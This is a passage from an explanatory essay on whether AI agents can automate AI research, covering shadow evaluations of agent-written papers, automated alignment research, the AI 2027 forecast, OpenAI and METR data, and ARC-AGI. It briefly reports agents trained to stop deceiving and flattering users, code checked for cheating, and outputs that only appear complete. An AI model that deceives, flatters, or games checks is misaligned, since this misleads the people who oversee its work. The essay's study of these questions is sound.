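The new agent improved on Claude's work in one way: it found a real dataset whose distribution had changed, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it also ended with a negative result, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were too small and that it had contributed nothing new. They report no score from Nguyen for this run.

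It made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. More money might have helped this agent, but that is harder to argue for the Claude agents.

The result fits OpenAI's assessment in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model does not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

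### Why not send the papers to a conference?

Other groups have tested AI research agents by submitting their papers to blind peer review, where referees don't know who wrote a paper. AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the referees.

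Kirgis and colleagues think such acceptances are weak evidence because the decisions are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Referees also have only a few hours for each paper and often don't know the subject well.

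Noise in acceptance decisions helps a developer who can generate many papers. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰) and need not mention the rejections. Developers could largely solve this by announcing every submission in advance, because the acceptance rate over many papers would be informative even though each decision was noisy.

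Such a rate would still depend on whether referees with a few hours could catch faults like the circular word count. Nguyen and Africa could tell the agent's real progress from apparent progress because they had worked on the same questions for months.

### How much two rejections show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of producing a paper that the authors would at least weakly accept. If that estimate was right, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The chance of two failures falls below one in twenty only if the true success rate is above about 78%.

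The logs are more informative than the count. The agents made similar mistakes in all five runs, including two early trials and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither graded paper came close to acceptance. But all five runs used the same two questions. Both called for a new method, so agents may do better on research that extends existing work in small steps.

The study also has no human baseline. The NeurIPS experiments imply that each committee accepted only about a quarter of submissions, so most papers by human researchers also fail this test. A capable researcher from another field who had six days to answer Nguyen's question might also have received a 1. PaperBench compared agents with people working under similar conditions, but nobody has done this for a shadow evaluation. We therefore know that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a typical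 researcher.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. Such bias could easily lower a score, but it is less likely to explain the rejections, since anyone can check that a word list is a poor measure of personality or that a paper is too long. The agents' AI reviewers, which had no rival paper to defend, found many of the same faults.

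The people who ran the study also had a stake in the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of them in AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and released the reviews, as well as detailed logs for the one paper that has since become public. In a stronger design, outside experts would grade the agents' papers alongside attempts by people, without knowing which was which.

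The harness bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time. The two runs still failed in much the same way. A similar setup with an older Claude model had already built and released an iPhone app on its own for the same group's *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, so OpenClaw can support a long project. But the early trials without reasoning produced much worse papers than the final ones, and one model's PaperBench score nearly doubled when its harness was changed. We can't rule out that a better harness would help a lot.

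The original researchers had also spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave each agent only one question from a paper, with a budget based on what the original researchers thought that question needed. The Claude agents' unused money partly supports this reply. However, an agent that does not know what to do with its time will also have time left over, so we can't tell from unused resources whether the problem can be solved in six days.

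The study could not include Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The study is therefore evidence about models from mid-2026, and repeated shadow evaluations will be needed to show how quickly agents are improving.

### Ten problems with a score

Anthropic published a much more encouraging result in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of undesirable behaviour out of language models. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed both shadow evaluations.

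For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write a short description of it. After another copy of Claude checked the code for cheating, the agent spent about 30 minutes training a small model. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

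The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Training that raises a model's honesty score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives a combined score of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and the combined score is zero if there is no progress on one benchmark.

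The agents found effective methods for all ten behaviours. The top methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases the gains also appeared in Petri, a test in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the tested model's responses.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

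This comparison gives the agents a large advantage, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and so could not improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

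The methods may also have harmed the models in ways that the researchers' checks were too weak to detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### Does a measurable target explain the difference?

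Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. In both, the agents read papers, proposed ideas and ran experiments competently. The obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues gave their agents a trustworthy score after every attempt.

Poor judgement does much less harm when agents have a score. If an agent tries a bad idea, the score shows this within the hour and the agent tries another. If it drops a good idea too early, one of the other four agents may pick it up. The TabPFN agent, by contrast, had to decide whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small, and it repeatedly misjudged this.

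But the agents in the shadow evaluations also had a kind of target, since AI reviewers repeatedly rated their papers. Those ratings didn't improve much. One reason may be that an agent can't easily tell from a "weak reject" on a whole paper which change would help, whereas it can tell from a benchmark score whether its last change worked. In Scholl's terms, the benchmarks gave the agents a progress criterion as well as a solution criterion. The benchmarks also allowed about 150 attempts, compared with fifteen rounds of revision in the shadow evaluations.

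The standard of success also differed, because a method only had to work, while a NeurIPS paper has to contribute something new. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% used the same basic approach from the existing literature. Nguyen rejected the TabPFN paper partly because it repeated known methods, and he might well have rejected many of these for the same reason. But a known method that works is good enough for a company that wants its models to stop flattering users.

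In Anthropic's study, people had also done much of the difficult thinking before the agents started. They decided which behaviours mattered, chose several benchmarks for each and inspected examples by hand. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Choosing a good set of benchmarks is itself part of the research, and the personality agent failed at a similar task when it settled on a word count.

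To separate these explanations, researchers could give the TabPFN agent a collection of real datasets, some with a known drop in accuracy, and score its alarm automatically. If the agent found a good alarm, the missing ability would be designing the test, but if it still failed, the problem may be too hard for the model. Researchers could also ask Anthropic's agents to reduce deception without giving them benchmarks. Until someone runs these tests, a measurable target is the most plausible explanation for much of the difference, though the number of attempts and the demand for novelty probably matter too.

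In an Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, with ratings from Petri's AI judge as the only score. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. An AI judge can therefore provide a usable target where no fixed answer exists, but the researchers doubt that their results extend to open-ended research that is hard for people to supervise, where a judge's mistakes could go unnoticed.

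How much this matters for forecasts depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. AI as Normal Technology applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose AI does the measurable part of research 100 times faster and the rest at the old pace. Research as a whole then goes only about twice as fast if the measurable part is half of the work, about nine times as fast if it is 90%, and about 50 times as fast if it is 99%. A forecaster who knows exactly how well agents do on RE-Bench, but not how much of the work is measurable, could still be wrong by a factor of 25 about the pace of research.

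The fraction may also change, because researchers who can have agents test 150 methods over a weekend have a good reason to turn more of their questions into benchmarks. For example, a team worried about a new kind of deception might spend a month building tests for it, then have agents search for a fix. This would speed up some research that now looks open-ended, if the tests measure the right thing.

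## The AI 2027 forecast and the records of work inside AI companies

Anyone who uses benchmarks to predict when AI will automate AI research has to allow for the work that benchmarks leave out. The AI 2027 forecast includes numerical estimates of that allowance. OpenAI and Google have since published figures on how often agents succeed at tasks from their own researchers, and METR has spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, so we can now compare the forecast with real research.

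### From a benchmark to a date

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. Such a system can do all the coding involved in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The definition does not require the system to choose which experiments are worth running, an ability the forecasters treat as a later milestone.

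AI 2027 used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecaster decides what horizon a superhuman coder would need at an 80% success rate, then calculates when the trend will reach it. A forecaster who thinks METR's tasks are tidier than real research can compensate by requiring a longer horizon, such as a year of work instead of a month.

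How much this delays the forecast depends on the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, n doublings take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 40 months, no matter how long the required horizon is. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, roughly the longest in early 2025, and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

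| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9.3 | 37 months | 25 months |
| One year of work | 13.0 | 52 months | 30 months |
| A hundred years of work | 19.6 | 78 months | 35 months |

Requiring a century of work instead of a month delays the forecast by more than three years if each doubling takes the same time, but by only ten months if each doubling takes less time than the last. A forecaster who assumes that doublings get faster is therefore largely assuming that the tidiness of the tasks hardly affects the date.

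One argument for this assumption is that an AI system that could do anything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible, the trend must curve upwards at some point. But the argument doesn't show when the curve begins, and a forecaster who starts it in 2025 gets a much earlier date than one who starts it in 2030.

### Adding time for each gap

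The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. The forecasters extrapolated its scores to estimate when agents would saturate it, which means roughly matching the strongest human results. They then listed the gaps between RE-Bench and the harder job of a superhuman coder. The job's tasks take longer, involve larger and more complex programs, and don't come with a score after each attempt. The coder must also work on several projects that affect one another and have skills specific to a leading AI company. The forecasters added a gap for cost and speed, and another for anything they had missed.

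The AI 2027 forecast estimated how long AI progress would take to close each gap. Its simulations drew a value for each estimate, added those times to the saturation date, and shortened the total to account for better AI systems speeding up research along the way.

This expresses representativeness in months. For example, Scholl's objection about missing progress criteria corresponds to the gap for working without external feedback. If a forecaster allows six months to close that gap and it takes three years, the superhuman coder arrives up to two and a half years later than forecast.

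Making each assumption explicit has an advantage over drawing a line through benchmark scores, because critics can dispute one gap at a time. But in April 2025 the forecasters had almost no data on how long any of the gaps would take to close. Adding the time estimates together also assumes that developers close the gaps one after another. Developers can work on larger programs and missing feedback at the same time, which would make the total too long. The catch-all gap is the only allowance for any important difficulty missing from the list.

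### How the forecast has fared

The year 2027 was close to the authors' most likely date, but their median estimates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out. A superhuman coder that arrived in 2029 would therefore contradict the scenario but still be consistent with the authors' probability estimates.

When the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication rather than the predicted 23, or around March 2028. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

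The AI 2027 forecasters moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Naam, one of their critics, notes that their recent updates still project an AI takeoff fairly soon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks progress is now ahead of the scenario. He wrote on his blog, thezvi, that METR's findings at Anthropic put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of AI 2027.

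These assessments conflict partly because the grading covers many of the scenario's predictions, while Mowshowitz compares the pace of research at one company. Neither directly measures whether agents can do a researcher's coding tasks on their own, as the superhuman coder is supposed to.

### The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November 2026. It covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents during their normal work. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

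The rate varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two more, for technical questions and environments, from *iXBT*'s Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
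| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

These figures only partly fit Scholl's argument, which implies that agents should do worst where results are hardest to check. The low score for building environments fits, because building a good one involves deciding what a model should learn and how it might cheat. But agents did even worse at inference code, which engineers can test for speed and correct output. That code has to work with a company's hardware and many other programs, so size and complexity may be the main obstacle. In the AI 2027 method, that would be a different gap from missing feedback.

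Success rates varied similarly across broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured success on these tasks up to July. An AI agent classified past sessions by looking for evidence of whether the task had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI did not time people on the tasks or set a test for each task in advance. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and dropped any point on its trend chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

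Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose the classifier cannot classify the outcome of 40 of 100 sessions, and agents succeed in 46% of the other 60, or about 28. The true success rate across all 100 could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Sessions with a clear outcome are also more likely to involve checkable work, so this record of real research may share some of the bias that critics find in benchmarks.

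The rise since March may not come entirely from better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks and inference coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

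In September, OpenAI reported notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. That shift would raise the overall success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. But the company also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. We can't tell from the published totals which effect was larger.

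Researchers also choose which work to delegate. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. The 46% success rate therefore applies to work that researchers thought worth giving to an agent, and the rate across all AI research work is probably lower.

OpenAI announced in the same September post that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the later figure of 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, because an agent can complete some tasks that would take a person days and still fail most of those that would take an afternoon, especially when nobody helps it.

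### A factor of 33

Naam compares company data with the horizons that benchmarks imply. He takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converts it to a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the result is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times the horizon from the data Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The AI 2027 scenario predicted horizons 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

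If the factor of 33 is correct and both trends double every 3.6 months, real work lags benchmarks by about 18 months, since 33 is about five doublings. The scenario's horizon is 111 times the internal estimate because it is about 3.4 times the benchmark-based estimate, which is itself 33 times the internal one. Measured in doublings, roughly a quarter of the scenario's error comes from predicting faster progress on benchmarks, and three-quarters comes from the difference between benchmarks and work at OpenAI.

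Naam also gives much larger ratios. He estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

METR has not measured anything close to 26.7 hours at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. That is well beyond the working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra. The factor of 33 is easier to defend. It implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success, and so about 26 to 40 hours at 50%. Even that range is above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR said in May that its measurements were unreliable.

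The choice of 80% also matters. A rough calculation with OpenAI's two published success rates for each month shows why. If we fit METR's curve to them and treat the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a scale of doublings, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

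The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. This agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. But the agents still improved a good deal, nearly tripling their success rate on the longer tasks. That improvement flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon. The 80% figures in this calculation are also extrapolated to tasks far shorter than two hours.

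At 50% success, the benchmark horizon is a working week, about 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, real work lags the benchmarks by 15 months. If internal horizons keep doubling every five months, real work will take about 21 months to reach the current benchmark level, and the gap will continue to grow.

### What else could explain the gap

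METR's tasks and OpenAI's tasks differ in more than realism. METR tries to include only tasks that can be done, but a researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be a hardware fault, or might abandon an idea halfway. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible and the 80% target applied only to the rest, the rough estimate for October would rise from 16 to 26 minutes.

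The human times may differ even more. METR's come mostly from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. OpenAI uses the estimated time a human would take, but its definition doesn't specify how well that person knows the company's code. This difference could account for much of the factor of 33 if the classifier estimated times for an experienced OpenAI researcher, but would account for very little if it estimated them for a newcomer.

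Researchers also write instructions differently when they expect to stay involved. The instructions for a METR task have to be complete because nobody will answer the agent's questions. A researcher working with an agent can start with a loose request and correct the first attempt. That might be efficient, but the agent would succeed less often on such requests without help.

Together, these differences could reduce the factor of 33 considerably. If different human times accounted for a factor of five and impossible tasks for 1.6, the remaining gap would be about fourfold, or seven months. But the data also make the agents look better than they are, because OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes and its researchers chose which tasks to delegate. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons should not be read as the length of task a company can give an agent without supervision,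 but it is much weaker evidence for any particular lag.

Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The figures it has published are more flattering than OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Nobody has audited this figure. It also can't be converted into a time horizon and compared with OpenAI's without the tasks' lengths and the rule for counting a success.

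### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI, rather than counting how many tasks agents complete. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark results for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithms, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In passages quoted by thezvi, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3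 or 3.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, followed by progress at the usual rate. The newer internal models make that interpretation harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, and would alone have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

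Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The Indian Express reports that the company also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

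METR's access to internal data still makes its report more informative than a company's account of itself. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with that data and concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to impress investors before its stock-market debut.

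### An index of checkable tasks

The AECI has the same weakness as the benchmarks behind AI 2027. METR acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast at such tasks but no faster at choosing research questions, the index would still show the rate of improvement doubling.

Anthropic may also focus on its own benchmarks, which could inflate the company's index compared with Epoch AI's independent evaluations. *Forecasting AI Futures* raised this possibility about Mythos Preview in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

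The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR warns that progress during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster than that baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would be only 1.5. Part of the baseline period also came before developers widely adopted reasoning models, which Epoch AI identified as the driver of the acceleration it found in April 2026.

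OpenAI's own index shows a smaller increase. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole industry since late 2024. The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline, and the Anthropic and OpenAI comparisons use different starting dates and benchmarks, so they don't show that Anthropic is accelerating more than OpenAI.

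Reports from staff would be useful independent evidence if they were reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys.

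The meaning of such a multiple is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict interpretation of an earlier claim. On this reading, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if all its technical staff worked at four times their normal speed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

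### Faster research with unreliable agents

OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours, yet METR thinks AI has helped to nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. The findings come from different companies, but they would be compatible even within one. A researcher who gives an agent a task loses only the time spent on instructing it and checking the result. If this takes c hours, the task takes T hours by hand, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then the researcher should expect to spend

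c + (1 − p) × T

hours on it. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and instructing and checking take half an hour. At March's success rate of 23%, the researcher spends an average of 2 hours 49 minutes, which hardly justifies the trouble. At October's 46%, the average is 2 hours 7 minutes, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast.

An agent that needs help once has failed to work independently, but it may still have saved most of the researcher's time. OpenAI found that in the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention by a person. If half of the failures in the example could be fixed with another half hour of the researcher's attention, the average time would fall to about 1 hour 27 minutes. The work would then go twice as fast, even with unaided success still at 46%.

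The same calculation can explain why AI sometimes slows people down, as it did in METR's 2025 trial. If instructing and checking took an hour, trying the agent first in March would have taken more time than it saved. Researchers who trust an agent's work too readily may also lose time later, since TechRadar reports that tasks that appear complete can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction.

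OpenAI's researchers evidently think agents are worth the resources they use. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four at once, and the median researcher's daily use would have cost a customer about $2,400. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's people. These trades were hypothetical, but giving up computing power would be a real sacrifice for an AI researcher, so respondents were less likely to answer carelessly than if they had been asked about productivity.

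By Amdahl's law, research as a whole speeds up less than the delegated tasks do. If those tasks make up half the work and go twice as fast, the overall speedup is only about 1.3 times. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and it expects computing power to limit the number of experiments. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

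People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

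AI systems could therefore speed up research considerably before any of them is a superhuman coder. METR had made this point in its May review, criticising Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Benchmarks that represent only the routine parts of research can still help predict this speedup, because routine work takes up much of a researcher's day. They are less useful for predicting when a company could do without its researchers, because agents would then have to succeed at the parts people now keep for themselves.

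OpenAI could measure how much its agents have improved by giving each new model the same random sample of tasks that its researchers worked on in March, including some they never delegated. Using the same tasks would remove the effect of changes in what people delegate. If experienced researchers judged the results without knowing which model had produced them, OpenAI could also measure how fast its agents improve at work that no program can score, which neither AI 2027 nor METR's investigation could do.

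## Novel thought: ARC-AGI puzzles and open problems in mathematics

OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with nearly all the important ideas behind the company's recent models. Adam Scholl thinks benchmarks don't measure this ability, because none of their tasks requires a new idea. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as new.

A task can be new to the person attempting it, like a crossword they haven't seen before. A result can be new to the world, like the first proof of a theorem. A concept or question can also be new, like Claude Shannon's mathematical definition of information, which let researchers state and prove theorems that nobody could have stated before. A person can achieve one kind of novelty without the others. Solving a crossword adds nothing to human knowledge, and a mathematician can prove a new theorem using century-old concepts.

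ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, tests whether AI systems can handle unfamiliar tasks. Open problems in mathematics test whether they can produce new results. AI systems improved greatly at both in 2026. There is much less evidence that they can come up with new concepts and questions.

### Learning a rule from examples

ARC-AGI grew out of a 2019 argument by the computer scientist François Chollet that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. A chess program that beats every human may be useless at draughts. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how little knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at a range of unfamiliar tasks. If two people who have never played cards reach the same standard at a new game, one after five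 hands and the other after 500, the first has acquired the skill more efficiently.

The original ARC-AGI puzzles consist of pairs of coloured grids. In every pair of a puzzle, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In the first pair of a simple invented example, the input has a red shape of five squares on the left and a blue shape of two squares on the right, and the output has only the red shape. The rule might be to keep whatever is red, whatever is on the left or whatever is largest. In the second pair, the input has a red shape of three squares on the left and a green shape of six on the right, and the output has only the green shape. Of the three rules, only "keep the largest" fits both pairs. The solver then gets a grid with shapes of four, seven and five squares, and should keep the one with seven.

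Solving an ARC-AGI puzzle takes no specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles doesn't give the answer. But practice on many puzzles may help a solver guess what kinds of rule the designers tend to use.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a special test that let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run programs, it started with a program to find its way through this maze. It later added programs for fighting and for predicting the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

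Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything at random earns a low score. ARC Prize set a human standard by testing about 500 members of the public (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). For each level, the standard is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory.

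| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, the only record Astra keeps of its earlier reasoning is the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra did better on OpenAI's system with no reasoning effort than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

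The standard harness is better for measuring progress, because its conditions stay the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol got its score on the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. But Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of what it can do in practice, since a company using the model would normally want it to remember its own reasoning.

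Low scores on the standard harness can therefore be misleading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its record condensed. Anyone who took the leaderboard as evidence that models couldn't learn the game would have been wrong. But tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so memory management alone is unlikely to explain how well Astra did.

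With OpenAI's memory system and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions used even after AI systems learned to complete the games. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Every game also has a fixed goal, unlike much of the real world.

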